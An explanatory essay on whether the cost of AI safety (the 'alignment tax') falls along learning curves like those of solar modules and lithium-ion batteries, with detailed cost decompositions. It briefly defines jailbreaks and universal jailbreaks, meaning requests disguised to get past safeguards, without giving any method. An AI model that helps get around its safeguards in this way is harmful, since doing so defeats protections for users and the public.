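# Whether AI safety has a cost curve like those of solar power and batteries

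## How learning curves work and what counts as the cost of AI safety

A learning curve describes how the cost of making something falls as its makers gain experience. For some technologies, the cost of a unit drops by about the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles, which is regular enough to forecast. Solar modules and lithium-ion batteries have followed this pattern for decades, and governments have built energy policy on it. AI safety is the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems, whether a person misuses a system or the system itself acts against its developer's wishes. That work takes money and time, and sometimes it makes the system less useful. If those costs fell along a learning curve, a government or a company could plan on safety becoming cheap, and could speed up the fall by paying for more of it early. Checking whether they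 do means first establishing what a learning curve requires, and then identifying the thing whose cost is being measured in AI safety.

### Wright's law

The regularity is named after Theodore P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, who in 1936 published a study of how production quantity affects the cost of airplanes. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, Wright numbered the airplanes in the order the factory built them and plotted the cost of each, or one component of that cost, against its number. The curve fell and gradually flattened, and on logarithmic scales it became a straight line. The data were thin, with fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in the other. Each doubling of production cut labor hours by 20 percent, according to *Where are my damn learning curves?*, an essay on manufacturing costs.

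A straight line on logarithmic scales corresponds to a power law:

C(x) = C₀ (x/x₀)^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, meaning every unit made so far, and C₀ is the unit cost when cumulative production was x₀. The constant b sets how steep the curve is. Every doubling of x multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b), so the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), which economists call the learning rate. *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology* applies the same formula to power plants, with cumulative installed capacity as x.

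Suppose the learning rate is 26 percent. Then 2^(−b) = 0.74, which makes b about 0.43. Ten doublings of cumulative production multiply the cost by 0.74^10, or 0.049, so about 5 percent of the starting cost remains. With a learning rate of 10 percent, the same ten doublings would leave 35 percent. An industry that has made a thousand units reaches about a million after ten doublings and about a billion after ten more. A young technology can therefore get cheaper quickly, but the same percentage fall takes far more production once the technology is old.

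Mishina studied the B-17 bomber, which Boeing built in Seattle during the Second World War. The first five airplanes of the production version, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labor each. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316. The usual statistical fit gives a b of 0.472, or 27.9 percent fewer hours per doubling of cumulative output. The curve is much shallower in dollars, partly because materials dominated the cost of an airplane. The price the government paid fell only from $242,200 to $144,824. Hours per airplane also went back up, to 21,357 in December 1944, after Boeing began cutting production. Cumulative output was still growing, so experience alone cannot explain the pattern.

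Researchers have long disputed what else might explain the pattern. Learning by doing means that workers and engineers improve with production experience. Economies of scale mean that a larger plant or purchase lowers the unit cost at a given time, even if nobody has learned anything. Wright listed causes of both kinds, including the growing proficiency of workers and the spreading of machine set-up time over more airplanes. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright took care not to call his result a learning curve, and that only one of his three explanations is unambiguously about learning by an organization. Statistics can seldom separate the two effects, because cumulative output is the sum of yearly output and both rise together in a growing industry.

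Costs may also fall with time rather than with cumulative production. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production records for 62 technologies and tested six proposed laws on them. They fitted each law to the data up to some past year, forecast the later costs and measured the errors. Wright's law did best, but a generalized form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, came close. If cost falls exponentially at rate m and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, cost also follows Wright's law, with b = m/g. Most of the 62 industries grew roughly this way, so their records fit both laws about equally well.

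Which law holds matters for policy, because a subsidy that raises production brings lower costs sooner only if production, rather than time, drives the fall. The best evidence for production comes from a case where low prices cannot have caused the demand. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* describes a study by François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer of American military purchases in the Second World War. Orders rose because of the war, prices fell as cumulative output grew, and the fall slowed once demand shrank. This supports a causal role for production, though larger plants, and not only experience, may have lowered costs. Our World in Data also cautions that most technologies do not follow Wright's law, including bicycles, fridges and coal power plants.

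### The three ingredients

Any cost curve needs a unit of output that stays the same over time (such as a watt of solar capacity), a cost or price per unit, and production figures that can be added up to give a cumulative total. Nagy and colleagues included a technology in their database only if its records met these conditions. They also asked for at least ten years of cost and production figures with no gaps.

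Of the things a learning curve requires, a fixed unit is usually the hardest to find. Nagy and colleagues concede that a transistor in a modern chip performs quite differently from a separate transistor of decades ago, although both count as one transistor. A good unit measures the service provided, so it still applies when the device changes. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, used a kilogram of payload carried to low Earth orbit, which means the same thing in 1960 and 2025 even though the rockets differ. Over more than 4,400 launches, the average cost fell from $87,023 to $3,868 per kilogram, or 21.2 percent for each doubling of cumulative payload. Within a single family of rockets, it fell only about 6 percent per doubling. In the last three decades, the shift of payload to cheaper rockets contributed more to the decline than learning within each family did. AI developers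 replace their products every few months, so a unit tied to one model would no longer be usable once that model was replaced.

### How developers build, protect and serve a model

The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, the kind behind chatbots. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the developer tunes those numbers until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of writing. A pretrained model can continue a text, but it does not reliably follow instructions or refuse dangerous ones.

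After pretraining, developers train a model further to shape its behavior. In the early 2020s, people wrote sample prompts and good answers, and the developer trained the model to imitate those answers. People then compared pairs of the model's answers and marked the better one. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict those judgments, and the developer adjusted the first model toward answers that the reward model scored highly. This last stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers have since changed many of the details, but they still pretrain the model before shaping its behavior.

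The developer then runs the finished model on chips in data centers, and users send it prompts through an app or from their own software. Producing an answer is called inference. The developer pays for training once per model and for inference with every answer. Safety costs also fall into these two groups, with some incurred once per model and others with every answer.

A safeguard is any technical measure that stops a deployed model from giving dangerous help. One kind is refusal training, which changes the model itself. Another is a classifier, a model that labels a prompt or response as harmful or harmless and can block it. A classifier's inference overhead is the share of extra computing it adds to each use. An activation probe has very little overhead because it is a tiny classifier that uses numbers the main model has already computed.

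A safeguard can wrongly block a harmless request, such as a nursing student's question about a lethal dose. This is called a false refusal. It can also miss a harmful request that has been worded or disguised to get past it, a technique called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain. Setting a classifier to block more will usually stop more jailbreaks but also produce more false refusals. We can therefore learn little from a safeguard's price unless we also know how much protection it provides and against whom.

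### The alignment tax

*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) defines alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned alternative. Researchers had named this cost before they had many measurements of it. The *Alignment Tax* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, warns that the word "tax" can mislead, since the cost may consist of developer time, computing or lost performance as well as money. The entry also describes two extremes, one in which there is no tax and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, and another in which alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none.

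*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea of an alignment tax to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and the spread of the term to Paul Christiano. Christiano had run the language model alignment team at the AI company OpenAI, according to the podcast AXRP (2021). In a 2019 talk, posted as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), he placed the tax within a scheme that divides the problem of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects on the world. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, noted in a comment that the tax applies to alignment and not to competence. The tax in this sense excludes the cost of making a well-meaning system more reliable.

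Christiano distinguished between paying the tax and reducing it. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* explains that paying it may require persuading individual developers or helping groups of them to coordinate. Reducing it means advancing the kinds of algorithms that are easier to align or making existing ones easier to align. If there is a learning curve, paying the tax on today's systems would also reduce it for later ones.

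Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, split the alignment tax into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). The performance tax is the loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. The development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, including researchers' time and payments to the people who supply feedback. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one aligned well enough to release. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly distinguishes performance, cost and date. In its example, training advanced systems to have human values might do very well on performance but badly on date.

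Leike proposed converting lost performance into a monetary cost. If the aligned model can regain its old score by using T percent more computing at inference, the alignment tax is T percent. The tax is 100 percent for a model that must always write two answers and keep the better one. For a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40 percent. By his own rule it should be 30, since the first of the four answers would have been necessary anyway. The method expresses different losses in the same unit, but it works only where extra computing can restore the lost performance.

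Leike's figures for the other two taxes are more relevant to learning curves. He guessed that developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely used model trained with human feedback, cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3, the model underneath it. Most of that expense did not depend on model size, so the same work on a model ten times larger would have been a far smaller share of the total, even without any learning. However, he expected that companies would in practice spend more on aligning their larger models.

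The time to deployment looks more like a real learning effect. OpenAI needed about nine months to go through the procedure the first time and about three by 2022, because it could reuse data and code. But two data points are too few to establish a curve, and Leike doesn't say how many models were aligned in between. He also calls the calculation flawed because more capable models will at some point need different techniques, for instance when people can no longer judge the answers themselves. Experience with the old method may then be of little help.

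All of these taxes depend on the system chosen for comparison. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that RLHF made models both safer and more capable, so the tax was below zero. Leike similarly reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to pretrained models of about the same size. But a commenter on the negative-tax essay objected that the same training could have rewarded helpfulness alone, and that the resulting model would probably be no less capable, and perhaps more so. The objection is sound if the aim is to isolate the cost of safety, because that requires measuring capability against a model that differs only in its safety training, and a raw pretrained model differs in other ways too.

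### The green premium

The alignment tax resembles the "green premium" in climate policy, which is Gates's (2021) name for the extra cost of a clean product over its polluting equivalent. Gates proposed the premium as a guide to where research money should go. *Where to innovate first The Green Premium*, from Gates's organization Breakthrough Energy, gives the example of ground beef at $3.79 a pound and a plant-based burger at $5.76, a premium of $1.97. The premium is negative when the clean product is cheaper, which Breakthrough Energy says is now true of heat pumps across the United States. It also says that the price of beef doesn't include the damage from emissions. Similarly, the price of an unaligned model doesn't include any harm the model does to others.

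Both the premium and the tax are differences between two costs, and a difference does not follow Wright's law even when one of the costs does. Suppose a clean product costs $150, its polluting rival stays at $100, and the clean product has a learning rate of 20 percent. The first doubling of cumulative production brings the clean product to $120 and cuts the premium from $50 to $20, a fall of 60 percent. The second brings it to $96 and the premium to minus $4, so the premium does not fall by a constant percentage. Researchers looking for a learning curve in AI safety should therefore track the cost of the safety measure itself, such as the computing that a classifier uses, and then calculate the tax from it.

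The comparison breaks down because safety is harder to measure in fixed units. A pound of food is a fixed quantity, and an engineer can measure the emissions from producing it. Two models labeled "aligned" may behave very differently under attack, and a safeguard that worked last year may fail against this year's jailbreaks. A falling cost could therefore mean either that safety has become cheaper or that developers are buying less of it. To show a learning curve, each proposed measure, whether it counts lost capability, added computing or an attacker's expenses, needs a unit of safety that keeps its meaning from one generation of models to the next, a cost per unit, and a count of the units produced so far.

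## Solar modules and the causes of their price fall

A solar module is a flat panel that turns sunlight into electricity. Manufacturers purify silicon, grow it into ingots, saw the ingots into thin wafers and turn each wafer into a cell that produces current. They then wire dozens of cells together and seal them behind glass. A watt of output under standard light is the same now as it was fifty years ago, so solar power has the fixed unit that a learning curve requires. Researchers have also broken the cost of a module into its parts, so they can study what produced the curve.

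### The price record

Solar modules cost about $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, according to Our World in Data. ITRPV (2026), the seventeenth edition of a yearly roadmap that 38 companies and research institutes prepare for the industry, gives a price of $0.09 for the end of 2025. By then manufacturers had shipped a total of 3,178 gigawatts of modules (a gigawatt is a billion watts). ITRPV plots each year's price against cumulative shipments and calculates a learning rate of 26 percent for 1976 to 2025.

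The estimate depends on the period. ITRPV calculated 24.9 percent two editions earlier and 25.8 percent in the edition after that. Older studies averaged about 20 percent. Our World in Data uses that average, although the prices and capacities it lists for 1976 and 2019 imply about 24 percent. These differences compound in a forecast, so after ten doublings the price would be 11 percent of its starting level at a 20 percent rate, but 5 percent at a 26 percent rate.

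Including recent years raises the estimate. From Our World in Data's figure for 2019 to ITRPV's for 2025, the price fell by more than 40 percent per doubling. This calculation is rough because the two sources count capacity and adjust for inflation differently. Much of the fall had little to do with learning. PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026) attributes the steep drops of 2023 and 2024 to overcapacity and intense competition, and the one-cent rise in 2025 mainly to Chinese reforms that stopped companies from adding capacity. Jäger-Waldau's *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 factories worldwide could make 1,635 gigawatts of modules a year, while buyers had installed 697 gigawatts that year. Some of those factories were too old to compete, but the surplus was still large. Companies with idle factories accept thinner margins, so prices can fall faster than costs.

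Prices have also deviated from the line in the other direction. Between 2005 and 2008 purified silicon was scarce and its price surged. ITRPV attributes the large deviations between 2003 and 2012, and again in 2016 and 2018, to market fluctuations. The longest price series also combine different kinds of data. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three sources, and the last, which starts in 2010, covers modules sold in Europe. These problems are much too small to account for a fall of more than 99 percent. But the learning rate is not accurate to the nearest percentage point, and a change of one or two points between editions is weak evidence of how fast the industry is learning.

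### A cost equation for a module

A learning curve leaves out what happens in the factory. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) wrote an equation for the cost of a module based on quantities engineers can measure, such as the area of a wafer and the price of silicon. They entered typical values for 1980, 2001 and 2012, then calculated how much each quantity had contributed to the fall in cost. They used manufacturers' costs because prices also include markups, which change with competition. In 2015 dollars, the cost per watt was $29.07 in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012.

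Their equation for the cost per watt is:

C = [α / (σAηy)] × [Avρp + cA + p₀(K/K₀)^(−b)]

The second bracket gives the cost of one wafer and its share of the finished module. Its first term, Avρp, is the cost of silicon. It multiplies the wafer's area A by v, the thickness of silicon used to make it (including saw waste), and by silicon's density ρ and price p. The term cA covers other materials, such as glass and metal paste, at a cost of c per unit of area. The last term covers labor, electricity, maintenance and depreciation. These cost p₀ per wafer in a plant of reference size K₀, and less as the plant's yearly output, K, grows. Kavlak and colleagues set b at 0.27, so a plant ten times larger spends 46 percent less per wafer on these items. This b describes an economy of scale and is different from the b in Wright's law, which applies to cumulative output.

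The first bracket converts cost per wafer into cost per watt. Full sunlight delivers σ = 0.1 watts to each square centimeter, and the module's efficiency η is the fraction of that power it turns into electricity. The yield y is the share of production good enough to keep, and α is the share of the module's surface that the cells cover.

The silicon term shows how the equation works. In 1980 a typical wafer measured 90 square centimeters and took about 52 grams of purified silicon, because roughly 80 percent of the material ended up as scrap or sawdust. At $126 per kilogram, the silicon cost about $6.60. The wafer produced about 0.8 watts, or 0.6 after accounting for the quarter of production that manufacturers discarded, so silicon alone cost about $11 per watt. By 2012 the wafer was almost three times as large but took only about 23 grams of silicon, at $26 per kilogram, and produced about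 4 watts, so silicon cost $0.14 per watt.

It is harder to say how much of the fall each variable caused, because they all changed together. Suppose a cost is a quantity times a price, the quantity falls from 10 to 5 and the price falls from 5 to 1. The cost drops from 50 to 5, a saving of 45. Cutting the quantity alone would have saved 25 and cutting the price alone would have saved 40, which adds up to 65. To avoid counting savings twice, Kavlak and colleagues multiply the logarithm of each variable's proportional change by an average of the cost it acts on:

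contribution = C̃ × ln(new value / old value), where C̃ = (C₂ − C₁) / (ln C₂ − ln C₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the costs at the start and end. In the example, C̃ is 19.5, so the change in quantity accounts for 13.5 of the saving and the change in price for 31.5, which add up to exactly 45.

Module efficiency rose from 8 percent in 1980 to 13 percent in 2001. More efficient modules get more watts from each wafer, which lowers all three parts of the cost per watt. The averages for the three parts add up to about $12.30, and the natural logarithm of 13/8 is 0.49. Multiplying the two gives about $6, so efficiency accounts for 24 percent of the $24.99 fall. The same calculation for the other variables gives the shares below.

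| Variable | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 | Share of fall, 1980–2001 | Share of fall, 2001–2012 | Share of fall, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | 8% | 13% | 15.2% | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cost of other materials per unit of area | – | – | – | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Silicon price per kilogram | $126 | $36 | $26 | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Silicon usage (thickness including waste) | 0.25 cm | 0.086 cm | 0.04 cm | 15% | 8% | 14% |
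| Wafer area | 90 cm² | 156 cm² | 243 cm² | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Plant size, megawatts a year | 1 | 13.3 | 1,000 | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Yield | 75% | 86% | 95% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Plant costs at a fixed size (p₀) | – | – | – | −5% | 4% | −4% |

The negative shares mean that p₀ rose and pushed the cost up. Kavlak and colleagues treat p₀ with caution because they chose its 1980 and 2001 values to make the equation match the recorded costs, so errors in the other data affect it. Some of those data are poor. For example, the table's 1980 silicon price of $126 per kilogram is the average of three sources that gave $66, $150 and $162. When Kavlak and colleagues varied the inputs, some variables changed rank (efficiency and other materials could trade places, for instance), but they judged the results robust overall.

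Each variable accounts for less than a quarter of the fall over the whole period. Kavlak and colleagues suggest that this may be why the cost came down so steadily, since progress on one variable could continue while another stalled. Some of the variables are also close to limits that a straight line on a learning curve does not show. Yield, for example, had reached 95 percent by 2012 and cannot pass 100.

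### Research, scale and learning by doing

To explain what people did to change variables such as efficiency and wafer area, Kavlak and colleagues assigned each one to a broader cause. They counted a change as research and development if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning by doing if it came in small steps from repeating routine manufacturing. Economies of scale covered larger plants, bulk purchases and larger suppliers.

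The study attributes the price reductions from changes in efficiency, wafer area and silicon usage to research, those from plant size to economies of scale, and those from yield to learning by doing. It splits the effect of other material costs equally between research and scale. It treats the silicon price differently in each period. Until the mid-2000s, solar manufacturers mostly used wafers that the semiconductor industry had rejected, so the fall in silicon prices before 2001 was largely a benefit from that industry. Solar demand then overtook semiconductor demand and silicon producers built much larger plants, so the study attributes the later fall to economies of scale.

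On these assignments, research accounts for 59 percent of the fall from 1980 to 2012, economies of scale for 22 percent and learning by doing for 7 percent. The remaining 12 percent or so has other causes, mainly cheap silicon from the semiconductor industry. The contributions of the separate variables imply shares of 61 percent for research, 19 percent for scale and 7 percent for learning by doing from 1980 to 2001, and 43, 47 and 7 percent from 2001 to 2012. Kavlak and colleagues describe research and scale as almost equal in the later period.

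The figures for the whole period mostly reflect the years before 2001, when $25 of the $28 fall happened. But a learning curve is based on percentage changes, and the later drop from $4.08 to $1.08 was 74 percent. Weighting each period by its percentage fall, on a logarithmic scale, lowers the share of research to about 54 percent and raises that of scale to about 30 percent. These figures are better for explaining the slope of the learning curve, although they are only a rough reworking of the published ones.

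The assignments also involve judgment. Factory workers may have helped to reduce silicon waste, for example, and Kavlak and colleagues tried attributing half of the gains in silicon usage and wafer area to learning by doing. They also tried attributing all of the savings on other materials to either research or scale. Across these alternatives, research accounts for about 35 to 70 percent of the decline over the full period, scale for 12 to 33 percent, and learning by doing for 7 to 20 percent. Research has the largest share in every case, though only narrowly in one.

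Practice on the production line, the process that gave learning curves their name, accounts for only a modest share of the fall in solar module prices, even if that share is 20 percent.

Martin Green, a solar cell researcher, raises a different kind of objection. In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (2019), he argues that the method overlooks chance encounters between people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. The equation cannot resolve this objection, because it can show that efficiency rose and how much that saved, but not whether efficiency would have risen if particular people had never met or a particular company had failed.

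### Other accounts of the same fall

The result depends heavily on the model, as an earlier study shows. Gregory Nemet's *Beyond the learning curve* (2006), which pioneered this approach for solar modules, also covered 1980 to 2001. Kavlak and colleagues report that Nemet attributed 46 percent of the fall in that period to plant size, 3 percent to silicon consumption and 3 percent to wafer area. They found 8, 15 and 11 percent respectively.

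Most of the disagreement comes from how the two models treat materials. Nemet assumed that every cost falls as plants grow. Kavlak and colleagues applied economies of scale only to costs other than materials, reasoning that a large plant needs as much glass per module as a small one. They used a steeper exponent, but on a smaller part of the cost. Nemet also left out materials other than silicon, which accounted for more than a fifth of the fall. Kavlak and colleagues also avoided measuring silicon in grams per watt, a unit that makes a more efficient cell appear to use less silicon and so counts the same improvement twice. Their model seems better, since it includes more of the cost and its total can be checked against real modules. Still, a change in plausible assumptions moved one cause's share from 8 percent to 46 percent, which is a good reason to distrust any single figure.

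Nemet agreed that learning by doing played a small part. In a companion paper, *How well does Learning-by-doing Explain Cost Reductions ...* (2007), he concluded that experience "only weakly explains" the changes in plant size, module efficiency and the cost of silicon. His later case study, *Solar Photovoltaics*, adds knowledge from other technologies to the list of causes and finds that no single cause predominates.

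Trancik's group at MIT has since looked for the specific innovations behind changes in the variables. In *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025) began with a cost equation from the group's earlier work for a complete home solar system, including the inverter, wiring, installers' time and permit. They searched the literature for innovations that had changed any term in the equation since 1970, then asked industry experts what they had missed. According to pv magazine, they identified 81, most of which came from outside the solar industry. Semiconductors and electronics were especially important sources. The list also includes changes that involve no hardware, such as faster permitting, which affect the parts of the system whose costs have fallen more slowly than the module's.

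The count of 81 depends partly on how an innovation is defined. Growing a single crystal by pulling it out of molten silicon counts as one innovation, although engineers improved the method in several distinct steps. Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues also warn that the number of innovations affecting a variable does not indicate how much money they saved, so the majority that came from outside the industry may not have produced most of the savings. In the 2018 paper, the MIT researchers estimated that at most roughly 23 percent of the savings came from outside, counting only changes in the silicon price, wafer area and plant costs. That limit now looks too low because it leaves out any gain in efficiency or yield that began in another industry.

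Improvements borrowed from other industries complicate Wright's law, which relates the price of solar modules to their cumulative production. If chipmakers found a better way to grow crystals, the price of modules would fall regardless of how many had been made, but the fall would still appear on the curve as a result of solar production.

### Whether deployment caused the fall

The solar record cannot show how much of the price decline came from production, because production grew so steadily. According to Our World in Data, cumulative capacity doubled about every two years from 1976 to 2019, so a price fall of 24 percent per doubling is also a fall of about 12 percent per year. Both descriptions fit the start and end of the record equally well. If prices would have fallen over time regardless of production, a government could save money by waiting instead of buying modules early.

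Nagy and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when Wright's law came out only slightly ahead. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared the errors of forecasts based on cumulative output, as in Wright's law, with those of forecasts based on time. It also found that Wright's law did slightly better, but in the vast majority of cases both forecasts missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Even large swings in yearly output do not help much to distinguish the two, because each year's output is a small addition to a large running total, which keeps growing smoothly, much as time does.

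The economist William Nordhaus went further and argued that the usual method makes learning look stronger than it is. Nordhaus, in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, describes a technology whose cost falls for two reasons, experience and progress from elsewhere. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out his model as follows:

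c = c₀Z^(−b)e^(−at)

The unit cost c depends on cumulative production Z, with b as the true strength of learning, and it also falls at a rate a that has nothing to do with production. Demand grows at a rate d for reasons of its own, and it responds to price with an elasticity ε, meaning that a 1 percent price cut raises sales by ε percent. If output grows exponentially, a researcher who plots cost against cumulative production will measure this exponent instead of b:

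measured exponent = (a + bd) / (d + aε)

Suppose that experience has no effect on costs, so b is zero. Suppose also that progress from elsewhere cuts costs by 5 percent a year, demand grows by 20 percent a year and the elasticity is 1. Output then grows by 25 percent a year, and the measured exponent is 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. That corresponds to a learning rate of 13 percent, even though nobody has learned anything from production. If the true learning rate were 13 percent, the same conditions would produce a measured rate of 22 percent. The measured and true rates agree only when a is zero, meaning that no progress comes from outside. For solar modules, a was surely above zero, because manufacturers took so much from the semiconductor industry.

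Nordhaus was concerned with the economic models that governments use to plan climate policy. These models calculate the cheapest mix of technologies over many decades. If the learning rate assumed for a technology is too high, the model overestimates the future savings from buying it now and includes too much of it in the mix. Nordhaus also found that estimates of learning depended heavily on the statistical method. According to Lafond and colleagues, some estimates changed by more than a factor of ten when he added a time trend.

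To separate the effect of experience from the effect of time, researchers need an industry whose output rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond and colleagues used American arms production in the Second World War, when orders depended on military needs and not on price. Output also rose quickly, leveled off and then dropped, so it did not increase steadily with time. Their main example is Ford's M-20 armored car. Production began in May 1943, peaked at 400 cars a month that September and had fallen sharply by the following spring, but the labor hours per car kept falling. Mishina had found that productivity on the B-17 stopped growing when Boeing scaled production down, but Lafond and colleagues say that this result does not hold across their data.

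They assembled three sets of wartime records and estimated the effect of experience with and without a time trend. The table shows their estimates converted to learning rates.

| Wartime records | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours for 152 production series (aircraft, ships and vehicles) | 16% | 14% | 33% |
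| Unit costs of 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in 7 branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

In all three data sets, the learning rate falls once a time trend is included, as Nordhaus predicted, but it does not fall to zero. Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress each explain about half of the fall in cost, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), still says that the two mattered "in roughly similar proportions". The evidence is strongest for labor hours. For contract prices, the effect of experience is no longer statistically significant once the trend is included, and it disappears if each branch has its own trend.

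The study shows that orders can lower costs, but not how. Lafond and colleagues had no product-level data on research spending, so their measure of "experience" includes any research that grew along with production. The effects also varied widely between products. Wartime factories mostly built large numbers of fixed designs, while solar manufacturers changed their product continually. If the half-and-half split applied to solar modules, production would account for a learning rate of about 14 percent instead of 26, and the rest of the decline would have happened with time. Nobody has shown that the split applies, but the calculation shows roughly how far off a forecast for a subsidy program could be.

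The cost equation also gives a rough estimate of how much subsidies contributed. Many governments enlarged the market for solar power by requiring utilities to buy it or by paying a guaranteed price for it. Kavlak and colleagues reason that this larger market led companies to build larger plants, gain experience and fund their own research. Spending records suggest that private and public research budgets were similar in size, so the researchers credit the market with half of research's contribution. Together with the contributions of scale and learning by doing, this comes to about 60 percent of the fall between 1980 and 2012. If private research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the figure would be roughly a third.

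This estimate is weaker evidence than the wartime study. Kavlak and colleagues did not compare places or periods with and without subsidies. They assumed that a dollar of private research lowers costs as much as a dollar of public research, and they credited all private research, larger plants and factory experience to policies that expanded the market. Some companies would have built larger plants without subsidies, particularly as modules became cheap enough to sell unsubsidized. The 60 percent is therefore better read as the share of the fall that came from these three sources than as the share that subsidies caused.

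The estimate does show that deployment contributed more than the 7 percent the decomposition assigns to learning by doing. Some of the 59 percent assigned to research was also a result of deployment, because a company that sells more modules has more money to spend on research and more reason to spend it. For policy, the important question is whether an improvement would have happened without the sales. Public laboratories and chipmakers could have made many of their discoveries in a world with few solar panels, but solar manufacturers would have had little reason to build plants a thousand times larger.

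A falling cost curve does not by itself show that deployment caused the fall. If an AI company plotted the computing cost of its classifiers against the number of prompts they had checked, the points might form a straight line on logarithmic scales simply because chips got cheaper while the company's business grew. To find out whether using the classifiers had made them cheaper, the company would need its own cost equation, with separate terms for the price of computing, the size of the classifier and the share of traffic it checks. It would also need a record of why each of these changed.

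## Lithium-ion batteries and the choice of unit

Capacity in watts describes most of what the buyer of a solar module gets, but batteries are harder to reduce to one number. A phone maker wants a battery that holds a lot of energy in a small space, while a grid operator has more room and wants one that lasts for thousands of charges. The price of lithium-ion batteries has fallen steeply for three decades, but the learning rate depends on which of these qualities a researcher counts as output.

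The basic unit of a battery is the cell. It has two electrodes, the cathode and the anode. A thin porous sheet called the separator sits between them, and a liquid electrolyte fills the gaps. Lithium ions travel through the electrolyte from the cathode to the anode during charging, and back when the cell supplies current. Manufacturers join cells into packs for cars and racks for power grids. A battery's energy capacity is the energy it holds when full, in kilowatt-hours (kWh), and its energy density is that capacity divided by its volume.

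### The price record

Published estimates of the learning rate for lithium-ion cells used to range from 14 to 30 percent. To find out why, Ziegler and Trancik assembled 90 series of data on prices, sales, patents and performance in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (2021). They traced the data to their original sources where they could, because many published series reused data from others. They combined the most reliable series into two price histories, one for all types of cell and one for cylindrical cells, the oldest shape. After adjusting for inflation, the price per kWh fell by about 97 percent from the first commercial sales in 1991. Between 1992 and 2016, it fell by about 13 percent a year in both histories.

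Much of the earlier disagreement came from the choice of years. When Ziegler and Trancik calculated a learning rate for every span of seven years or more in their own data, the results covered nearly the whole range in the literature. Simple extrapolations of the price series used in earlier studies reach $75 per kWh at dates almost 20 years apart. The new histories may have fewer independent sources than they appear to, because some of the underlying figures come from industry consultants who may have copied one another.

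### Cells, kilowatt-hours and liters

A learning curve for batteries needs a unit for price and a unit for cumulative production. Most studies use kWh for both. Ziegler and Trancik also used price per kWh, but measured production in cells as well as in energy capacity. They also tried a price that accounts for energy density. The table gives their learning rates for 1992 to 2016.

| What the researchers counted | Learning rate, all types of cell | Learning rate, cylindrical cells |
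|---|---|---|
| Number of cylindrical cells | – | 24.0% |
| Number of cells of all types | 20.4% | 21.7% |
| Energy capacity of cells of all types | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| Number of cells of the same type, with the price adjusted for energy density | 26.6% | 30.9% |

The first three rows differ because production grew at different speeds depending on how it was counted. Since 1992, yearly sales of cylindrical cells have grown about 2,500-fold, sales of all cells about 12,600-fold, and sales measured in energy capacity about 50,000-fold. Faster growth means more doublings, so the same fall in price gives a smaller percentage fall per doubling. Cylindrical cells have the higher learning rate even though their price fell no faster over time than the average.

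Suppose the price of batteries falls from $400 to $200 per kWh over ten years. In that time, the number of cells ever made rises from 1 million to 8 million, which is three doublings. Cells also become larger, so the total capacity ever made rises from 10,000 to 160,000 kWh, which is four doublings.

Counting cells: 1 − (200/400)^(1/3) = 20.6 percent per doubling

Counting kWh: 1 − (200/400)^(1/4) = 15.9 percent per doubling

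Both rates describe the same history correctly, but mixing them produces wrong forecasts. If total capacity grows another 16-fold, the second rate gives a price of $100 per kWh, while applying the first rate to the same growth would give $79. If price were also measured per cell, the learning would disappear. The average cell cost $4 at the start and now costs about $4.30, since later cells hold about 21 watt-hours each and the price is $200 per kWh. A company that measured its classifiers' output in prompts checked would have a similar problem if prompts grew longer.

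Ziegler and Trancik think that counting kWh understates the learning rate. Engineers learned to fit more energy into a cell of a given size, and counting kWh records that improvement as extra production experience. Their argument has some merit, but a cell is a poor unit in other ways, because a tiny earphone cell counts as much as a large car cell. For forecasting, kWh is more practical, since planners usually estimate future battery demand in energy, not cells. For all cells, the choice of unit changes the learning rate by only 1.5 percentage points, much less than the choice of years does.

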